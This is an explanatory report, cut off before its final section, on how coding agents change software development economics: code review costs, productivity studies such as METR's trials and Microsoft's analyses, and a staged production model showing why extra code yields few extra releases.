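# The economics of software development with coding agents: review costs, development speed, teams and jobs

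## How software is made and where coding agents come in

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and completes programming tasks from an instruction. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. Since early 2025, such agents have made code cheap to produce. Before releasing new code to customers, a company still has to decide whether it is right, traditionally by having another engineer read it. As code gets cheaper to write, the speed and cost of software development depend more on this review.

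### From request to release

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop charges the delivery fee twice whenever a customer pays with a gift card. Someone in customer support describes the problem in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and a team lead assigns it to an engineer. So far this has taken a few minutes of several people's time. This stage can take far longer for a new feature, because people first have to agree on what they want.

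The engineer opens a branch, a separate copy of the codebase where she can work without affecting anyone else. She finds the faulty lines, corrects them and tries out the page. Then she saves her edits with a short description as a commit, which the team can later undo. She spends much of this time understanding the old code.

When the fix is ready, she submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main codebase. Automated tests run, which uses some computing time. A colleague reads the changed lines, perhaps asks why the gift-card case needs its own rule, and approves. One of them then merges the change, adding it to the main codebase. The team later packages this and other merged changes into a release, a version of the software that users receive.

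In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) arrange these products in a hierarchy. Lines of code are at the bottom, followed by files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, each assembled from the layer below. Each step up requires additional review, coordination and design decisions, so a team that doubles its lines of code does not necessarily double its releases.

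Code review can be light. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) examined the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 44. The median change touched 24 lines, about the size of the checkout fix, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and over 80 percent needed at most one round of corrections. But Google's process was lighter than most, and other teams often wait more than a day for a first response.

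### What review is for

Software firms have reviewed code formally since 1976, when Michael Fagan described an inspection method at IBM with separate stages for planning, preparation, inspection and rework. The obvious purpose of review is to find defects before customers do, but reviewers are only moderately good at this. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarizes older research, including work at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird found that most review comments there concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at the company "do not find bugs", by which they meant deep errors of logic.

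Much of the value of those comments is that they keep the code maintainable. For example, a reviewer who knows the codebase will object to a fix that works today but copies the delivery-fee rule into a second place, where the next engineer may forget to update it.

Code review also spreads knowledge. The developers Sadowski and colleagues studied valued it as a way to teach each other about the codebase. Data from Microsoft suggest that people become good reviewers of a system largely by becoming familiar with its code through review. Only 33 percent of comments were found useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, compared with about 67 percent by the reviewer's third time in the same code.

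Code review also makes clear who is responsible for a change. Google's rules required approval from an owner of the affected part of the codebase and from someone qualified to judge the code's readability. If a change breaks an online shop's checkout page, the shop knows who wrote the change, who accepted it and whom to call.

In a position paper that presents no new experiment, Monperrus argues that agents can now serve the goals of review more cheaply than people can, and that firms should stop requiring a human reviewer for routine changes. The argument looks strongest on defects and style. It is more limited on responsibility, since Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

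A fair estimate is that engineers spent roughly a tenth of their working time reviewing code before coding agents, with a good deal of variation between firms. This excludes the time that code authors spend answering comments or waiting for them. Google's developers spent about three hours a week reviewing, or 7.5 percent of a 40-hour week. Researchers at Microsoft, drawing on earlier work, put the average at six hours, or 15 percent. Monperrus gives 10 to 15 percent and cites the Google study, but that study's figure is lower.

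A tenth was enough for review because reading code was quicker than writing it. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) writes that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anybody planning for it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026), a guide for GitHub, which sells coding agents, similarly says that writing code has become faster but the work around it has not.

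### Three generations of tools

The first AI tool that programmers adopted in large numbers was autocomplete. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where many teams store and review their code, launched Copilot in June 2022. The first version of Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a person typed. The engineer with the checkout bug would still have had to find the fault herself, accept or reject each suggestion, and do everything after that by hand.

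Synchronous agents followed in early 2025. The engineer describes the bug in a sentence or two, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She watches as it works, corrects it and approves what it proposes. She remains responsible for merging the result into the codebase.

An asynchronous agent works on a task alone and submits its finished changes for review. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. An engineer or the team lead assigns it an issue as they would a colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, makes the edits, runs tests and saves its commits to a draft pull request. Then it notifies the person, who can ask for revisions or merge the changes. The distinction between these two kinds of agent is now less clear, since Claude Code and Codex can work either way.

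The table follows the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, who map each generation to the layers of their hierarchy.

| Step | Autocomplete | Synchronous agent | Asynchronous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lines of code | Person, with suggestions | Agent, under supervision | Agent |
| Editing across files | Person | Agent, under supervision | Agent |
| Making commits | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
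| Preparing the pull request | Person | Person, with the agent's help | Agent |
| Combining changes into a project | Person | Person | Person |
| Releasing | Person | Person | Person |

Each generation of coding tools has increased how much code developers produce and changed when a person first reads it closely. With autocomplete, the author reads every line as it appears. With a synchronous agent, the author checks the work in passing. An asynchronous agent may deliver a pull request that no person has looked at, which makes the reviewer its first reader. Code review used to rely on an author who understood the change and could explain it, with the reviewer as a second reader.

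### How widely developers use agents

The broadest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its platform's activity. According to EconoTimes' summary, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. The number in September was 110 million, about six times the number in March. Developers and agents merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the twelve months through September.

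If agents drafted about 18 million pull requests in March and that was 17 percent of the total, GitHub received roughly 110 million that month. The same calculation gives at most 275 million for September, so the number of proposals awaiting a decision grew by a factor of up to 2.5 in six months. The number of pull requests that agents did not draft seems to have grown as well, perhaps because people who work with synchronous agents also finish more changes. These counts measure activity and include a lot of hobby work and experiments.

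The share was smaller in code that many others depend on. AI World (2026) examined a million repositories (each holds one project's code) of critical open-source software and found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026. That method misses agents whose users do not credit them, and May came before the steepest part of the rise on GitHub, so the two counts may conflict less than they appear to.

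*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, describes an April 2026 poll in which 37 percent of respondents used AI agents at work every day, compared with 14 percent in 2025. The site's larger annual survey drew more than 30,000 responses this year. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 percent of people who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Among AI users, 67 percent use it to generate code in areas they already know, 61 percent to hunt for bugs, and only 20 percent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

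The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because respondents chose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes this, and also that the survey changed the wording of its question on AI use in 2026. Even with these limits, the direction of the trend is hardly in doubt.

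In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 percent of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Under 7 percent said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

Agents have also begun to do some of the code review. Osmani, citing GitHub's figures, reports that by June 2026 Copilot had carried out more than 60 million reviews, ten times as many as less than a year earlier, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involved an agent.

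### What a review costs

Review cost, in the sense that matters here, is the full cost of deciding whether a change can be merged. It has four parts:

review cost = reviewers' time + machine fees + cost of delay + expected loss from missed defects

The last term is the chance of an escaped defect, which is one that gets past review into the main codebase, multiplied by the damage it does there.

An example with invented round numbers shows how these costs add up. A colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing the checkout fix at $120 an hour, which comes to $30. The fix waits four hours, and each hour of double charging costs the shop $5, so the delay adds $20. If one such change in a hundred contains a defect that the colleague misses, and that defect costs $5,000 in refunds and lost orders, the expected loss is $50. The total cost of the review is $100, but only the $30 would appear in a budget.

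Now suppose a machine reviews the change alone, immediately, for a fee of $1, and misses a defect in 2.5 percent of such changes. The expected loss rises to $125 and the total cost of the review to $126. This makes the machine review more expensive than the human one, and it would break even only if its miss rate fell to about 2 percent. On a page for the shop's own staff, where delay costs the same but a defect does only $200 of damage, the human review costs $52 and the machine review $6. Osmani warns that most advice on review comes from people for whom a failure would do far more or far less damage than it would for the reader. How much checking a change needs depends on what breaks if it is wrong, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it.

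Firms can end up putting more money and effort into review even though a single machine review has become cheaper, because the total also depends on the number of reviews. If the number of pull requests grows to 2.5 times what it was, the average cost of deciding on each one has to fall by 60 percent to keep total spending the same. If it falls by only half, the firm spends a quarter more than before. Firms may also buy more reviews when each one is cheaper. For example, a firm that once reviewed only finished pull requests may have a machine review every commit and keep the human reviewer as well.

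Demirer and colleagues build the constraint into their model. Where an agent does the producing and a person must approve the result, the usable output is

min(*a*, *φh*)

that is, the smaller of two quantities: *a*, the amount the agent produces, and *φh*, the hours *h* that people spend reviewing multiplied by *φ*, the amount they can clear in an hour. Say an agent opens 40 pull requests a week, and the engineer in charge has five hours for them and clears four an hour. Twenty get through. A faster agent would change nothing except the length of the queue.

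The shop can put more hours into reviewing, which raises its total spending and takes engineers away from other work. Or it can raise *φ* with machine reviewers, better tests or code that is easier to check. If *φ* rises without limit, people are no longer needed in the review step, and the speed of development depends only on the agent. Firms are now somewhere between relying on human reviewers and needing none. The question is how cheap code writing and increasingly cheap checking affect the speed of development, the shape of engineering teams and engineers' jobs.

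## How much faster agents make the writing of code

Estimates of AI's effect on an individual developer's speed range from a 19 percent slowdown, in a randomized trial in early 2025, to a threefold speedup, which technical workers reported for themselves a year later. Company records fall in between. At Microsoft, engineers who started using a command-line agent in early 2026 merged about a quarter more pull requests than they probably would have otherwise. That is a reasonable central figure for now, although those engineers chose to use the tool, and agents have improved since.

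Some studies measure how long tasks take and others count output, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A developer who completes 25 percent more tasks in the same hours spends 20 percent less time on each.

### Experiments with autocomplete

The early evidence concerned autocomplete. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot took 56 percent less time. But a small self-contained exercise is a poor guide to most professional work, which consists of changes to a large existing codebase.

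*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their other developers. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot raised the number of pull requests its users completed each week by 26 percent.

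Many of the developers who were given access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5 percent. The economists therefore divided the difference in output between invited and uninvited developers by the difference in use. If the invited group completed 10 percent more pull requests and its share of Copilot users was 40 percentage points higher, the effect per user would be 25 percent.

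This calculation magnifies the noise along with the effect. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 46 percent. The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 at Accenture and 54 at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. A difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change among adopters with the change among those who adopted later or never, was only 6 percent. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after a large layoff. Including that experiment's negative but very imprecise result lowers the overall estimate to 21 percent.

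### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The number of pull requests can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by timing tasks they had defined in advance. They ran the trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

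METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers typically recorded their screens and reported their hours, including the time they spent on corrections after review.

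The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. After the study they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured slowdown put it at 119. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a description of the trial, predicted about 61 minutes.

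The raw difference was larger, at 34 percent. The developers' forecasts suggested that the tasks assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, and the 19 percent figure is adjusted for this.

The screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reading it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. So developers did part of the review work before anybody opened a pull request.

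Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. An engineer who has maintained an online shop's checkout page for five years, for example, may fix the delivery-fee bug faster than they could explain it to an agent and check the answer. There is too little data to establish any one of these causes, and the researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

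The 19 percent figure is weak evidence about agents today, because the study had 16 participants and used models that developers have since replaced. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more relevant to later claims about agents, many of which rest on what users believe.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. The returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

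The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

A trial can miss most of a real gain if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, if a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on four of them but does nothing for the other six, it saves 20 percent overall. If she keeps three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only about 7 percent.

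METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the rule against AI. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but the pay cut probably contributed. A comparison of the two trials therefore reflects changes in the developers and tasks as well as any improvement in the tools.

Working with agents in parallel made the time measurements doubtful. Developers would start an agent on one task and do something unrelated until it finished, so they found it hard to say how many hours the first task had taken. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

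METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the data from its second trial were "only very weak evidence" for how much. It considers the new estimates a likely lower bound, because the developers keenest to use AI and the tasks best suited to it were missing from the trial. The slowdown of early 2025 has therefore probably ended.

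### What developers report

Because trials had become so difficult, METR tried easier methods. In another February article, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model read condensed versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

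METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The estimates leave out work that people did without Claude Code and include work that nobody would have done by hand. If the checkout engineer has an agent build a dashboard of gift-card errors in one hour instead of spending sixteen hours on it herself, that counts as a sixteenfold time saving. But without the agent, she would have skipped the dashboard and lost very little. In a small sample of METR's pull requests, about 3.5 of 8 were this kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that applied a similar method to Codex's code, gives the same warning about its own estimates.

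Time spent on work other than coding reduces the overall speedup. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code at a fourfold saving and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is a factor of 2.5. But if her job had always consisted of four hours of coding and four of meetings, the same agent would cut her day from eight hours to five, a factor of 1.6. Using the higher figure means treating all the extra code she now produces as worth the hours it would have taken to write without AI.

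To examine this difference, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown among other developers.

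These answers may overstate the gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

### Agents inside companies

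Company records of merged code don't depend on people's memory. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organizations that used Cursor's agent by default with eight similar ones that did not. The adopters merged 39 percent more pull requests. The share of changes that teams soon reversed did not rise significantly, and the share of bug fixes fell. However, the comparison group was small, and a firm that adopts an agent early may be changing other things at the same time.

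Sarkar has since worked with Cursor on data from 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. In a post on Cursor's website, *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports that developers used AI more as the models improved. The increase alone does not show how much faster they worked.

Microsoft has produced two studies of its own engineers, which share an author but cover different tools and periods. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers through 43 weeks of 2025. It covered Copilot inside the code editor but not its command-line agent. It compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences in skill or role, and controlled for hours spent in the editor and the browser. Engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than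 in weeks without it, 39 percent more in weeks of moderate use and 21 percent more in weeks of light use.

The 40 percent is therefore the difference between two kinds of week. Engineers did not use Copilot in about a third of the weeks. Weighting each level of use by how often it occurred gives an average gain of roughly 23 percent, if Copilot caused the differences.

Heilman and colleagues ran several checks on that assumption. Use of Microsoft's AI tools in Word, Teams and similar programs did not predict more pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI in a given week is unlikely to explain the increase. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted her teammates' output, which is evidence against shared deadlines as the cause. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so they were not neglecting review to write more code.

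Easier tasks or a burst of motivation could still raise both Copilot use and output in the same week. Typing more may also raise measured use directly, because autocomplete then makes more suggestions and the measure includes the number shown. Both problems would make Copilot's effect look larger than it is. However, holding working hours constant hides any gain from Copilot freeing up time, which would make the effect look smaller. It is unclear from the study which error is larger.

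The second study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers agents proper. It examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that engineers run from a text terminal, between January and April 2026. It estimates how much active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January would have merged without it, based on their earlier record and the output of colleagues who never used the tools. These early adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

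The researchers tested their method by repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and they found no effect, as they should. The gain lasted, at 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, where the gain disappeared by the third month.

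A separate analysis compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. The 50 percent figure probably exaggerates the benefit of heavy use, because anyone who used an agent on five days also worked on all five. The gain was about 25 percent in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11 percent in weeks with Claude Code, a difference that perhaps arose because engineers used the tools for different tasks. All the researchers in both studies worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

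### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tools | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Random early access at three companies | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Chat and early agents, early 2025 | Coin flip for each task, 16 developers | 19% more time per task |
| METR, second trial | Agents, from August 2025 | Coin flip for each task, 57 developers | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |
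| LeadDev, on Sarkar | Cursor's agent, 2025 | 24 organizations against 8 | 39% more merged pull requests |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in the editor, 2025 | Same engineer, heaviest-use weeks against weeks without | 40.5% more pull requests |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Early adopters against their estimated output without agents | 24% more merged pull requests |

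The first and last rows use different baselines, so they don't show that agents help no more than autocomplete did. In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the comparison group mostly had no AI. Microsoft's engineers in 2026 had already had Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24 percent is in addition to whatever they gained from the older tools.

Familiarity with the code explains some of the variation, but perhaps less than the first METR trial suggested. The new recruits in the second trial worked on some smaller and newer projects, so they should have gained more than the returning developers if AI helps least in mature projects that developers know well. Their measured gain was smaller, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the missing tasks may have distorted both figures.

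The effect of experience is similarly unclear. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among junior and recently hired developers. In Microsoft's 2026 data, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than people at the levels between them.

Self-selection can bias an estimate in either direction. A trial that forbids AI on half the tasks can underestimate the speedup because the developers who benefit most decline to take part. A study of voluntary adopters can overestimate it because those developers are overrepresented. The average effect on all developers, including those who would use an agent only if their employer required it, might well be smaller than 24 percent.

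The measured speedup depends on which time researchers count as well as which developers they study. An agent can reduce the time a developer spends working without finishing the task sooner. According to *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI gave 20 experienced Copilot users tasks to do with Copilot and with an agent. Those who solved a task correctly spent 12.5 minutes actively working with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Total time, including the agent's own work, was about 28 minutes in both cases, so the benefit of using the agent depends on what developers do with the roughly 15 minutes when they aren't actively working on the task.

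Counts of code are easier to inflate than counts of finished tasks. In the first METR trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but still took longer. Pull requests are a better measure because somebody has to accept them, but their size can change. Heilman and colleagues found the largest increase, 70 percent, among pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers do not seem to have been splitting their work into smaller pull requests. However, an agent may edit more files than a person would to make the same change. Demirer and colleagues also show that releases increase less than the amount of code does.

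### How quickly the estimates go out of date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

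Models at the time of the first METR trial thus could not reliably do its typical two-hour task alone, whereas current models can reliably do much longer tasks. But time horizons are measured on tasks with answers that can be checked, and the maintainers of a mature project also care about documentation, style and whether a change fits their plans. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues saw agents get the core of a task right but leave out documentation and important tests.

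METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines AI's effect on a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate concerns the pace of AI research, and writing code is only one input to that research.

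No comparable measurement exists for ordinary software developers using the models of late 2026. Microsoft's data end in April, and at the growth rate METR reports, the time horizon has more than tripled since then. Agents probably save more writing time now than the 24 percent figure implies, especially for people who can give them long tasks and have other work to do while they wait.

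## Why most of the extra code does not become finished software

Developers who started using synchronous agents in 2025 changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before, but releases from the projects they worked on rose by only a fifth. Demirer and colleagues, who measured both, attribute the gap to the work people still do after the code is written, such as checking it, combining it with other changes and preparing a release. They have good evidence that the gains shrink before release, but their estimate of how tightly human work limits those gains is less certain because it depends heavily on line counts.

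### How the comparison worked

The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to March 2026. The economists combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot to find out who used which tool and when. They identified Claude Code users by a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for the agent, and users of asynchronous agents by the pull requests those agents opened.

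They then paired each adopter with a developer who had never visibly used any of these tools. The partner had opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date (or in the same week, for some tools) and had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before that. The economists expressed each person's weekly output as a percentage of their own earlier average, then subtracted the partner's change from the adopter's. For example, if an adopter went from four commits a week to nine (up 125 percent) and her partner went from four to five (up 25 percent), the estimated effect is 100 percent. This matched event study is a form of difference-in-differences.

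Partners from a year earlier are useful because a developer in 2025 with no public trace of AI may well have used it in private. But the estimate then also includes the effects of anything else that changed on GitHub during that year.

New users experiment a lot. Commits rose 259 percent in the first week with an agent and later settled at a gain of about 109 percent. The main results therefore cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

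### The gain at each stage

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

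The last column is the sum of the three effects. Demirer and colleagues use this sum to describe a developer who has adopted every generation of tools. No single group achieved these totals, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

Asynchronous agents are an exception to the pattern because their effect on pull requests is about twice as large as on commits. This makes sense, since they open pull requests themselves. There is no estimate of their effect on releases because a release belongs to a whole project, and the data can't separate the agent's share from the person's. If an asynchronous agent helped a project ship, the gain is counted under synchronous agents, since that group includes people who used both.

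The gain in releases, 20 percent overall, also varied widely by tool. It was 29 percent for Claude Code users, but the estimates for Copilot's synchronous agent and Codex were close to zero. The difference may come from who chose each tool.

These averages count every developer equally, no matter how much they produce. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 11 percent more. On GitHub, the largest gains went to people who had done little before. Pull requests rose by 65 percent on average, but by 26 percent in the second-busiest tenth of developers and 9 percent in the busiest tenth. The gains among these busier developers are roughly in line with those at Microsoft, where engineers merged 24 percent more pull requests with command-line agents in early 2026.

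Totals for all public projects on GitHub show the same pattern. Since early 2025, merged pull requests have risen well above their earlier trend. New projects have also risen above theirs, but by less.

### Busy spells and placebo tools

People may adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which can make it look as if the tool caused the burst. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using two products that contain no AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro was a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its users, like Claude Code's, leave a file in the project that shows they use it.

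Adopters of GitHub Pro and Docker were much more active at first, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were up 14 percent for GitHub Pro adopters, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 23 percent for Docker adopters. Even if busy spells caused the entire 23 percent increase for Docker, synchronous agents would still have raised commits by about 86 percent.

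The same subtraction leaves much less of the gain in releases. Docker's adopters released 12 percent more, so the gain for synchronous agents would fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This probably subtracts too much, because Docker also helps people ship software and some of its new users in 2025 presumably had coding agents. Still, the true effect on releases could be closer to 10 percent than 20 percent, which would make the drop from the gain in code to the gain in releases even larger.

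### A model of production in stages

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of six stages, one for each row of the table. At the first stage, output is the effort that goes into writing lines of code. At each later stage, output depends on what the previous stage delivered and the effort put in at the current one. A pull request, for example, takes a set of commits and the work of fitting them together and explaining them.

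AI can add to the effort at a stage in two ways. It can amplify a person's work, as autocomplete does for typing, so that one hour counts as *B* hours. It can also produce the output itself, which a person must then review. In that case, people can use only as much of the agent's output as they have time to review, which is the limit min(*a*, *φh*).

In this model, *φ* (phi) is the amount of AI output that one unit of review effort can clear, so a fall in review cost means a rise in *φ*. If better tests let an engineer paid $120 an hour clear eight pull requests an hour instead of four, just as reliably, the cost of her time per pull request falls from $30 to $15. Approving changes without reading them would also speed her up, but it would raise the expected loss from missed defects, which is another part of the review cost.

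The idea that one poor step can hold back a whole process is older than coding agents. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models a product that passes through many tasks, where bad work on any one lowers the value of all the others. Charles Jones used similar reasoning about weak links to explain differences in wealth between countries (2011) and later applied it to AI (2026). As Demirer and colleagues summarize the later work, fully automating tasks that account for a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *s*). If those tasks make up a fifth of spending, output can rise by at most 25 percent, however good the AI is.

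Jones's tasks are spread across an economy. Demirer and colleagues apply the same logic to the successive stages of making one product.

### How much of a gain gets through

Suppose one stage's output grows by a factor *A* while effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor *G*:

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *θ* (theta) is the output elasticity, the percentage by which this stage's output rises when the previous stage delivers one percent more. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no limit to what extra code can achieve. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and even unlimited code raises output only to

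maximum G = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

This ceiling can be low. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and *σ* is 0.25, the study's estimate, then *ρ* is −3. When an agent triples the amount of code, *A*^*ρ* is 3^−3, or 1/27. Half of that plus one half is 0.519, and raising the result to the power −1/3 gives 1.245, so output at the next stage rises by about 25 percent. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and the gain is about 26 percent.

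If reviewers also become twice as productive, and the agent supplies enough work to keep them busy, review effort counts double. The second half of the sum then shrinks to one eighth of its size, which brings the total to 0.081 and raises output to 2.3 times its starting level.

| Change | Output of the next stage |
|---|---|
| Three times the code | 25% more |
| Unlimited code | 26% more |
| Reviewers twice as productive | 21% more |
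| Three times the code and reviewers twice as productive | 2.3 times as much |

Either improvement alone raises output by about a quarter or less, but both together more than double it. In this example, one percent more code initially raises output as much as one percent more review. Once the code has tripled, another one percent of code raises output by only 0.04 percent, while one percent more review raises it by 0.96 percent.

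The ceiling depends strongly on *σ*. With the same *θ*, an elasticity of 0.5, the value behind Jones's formula, would allow a gain of up to 100 percent, and an elasticity of 0.75 would allow up to 700 percent.

### Where the estimate of 0.25 comes from

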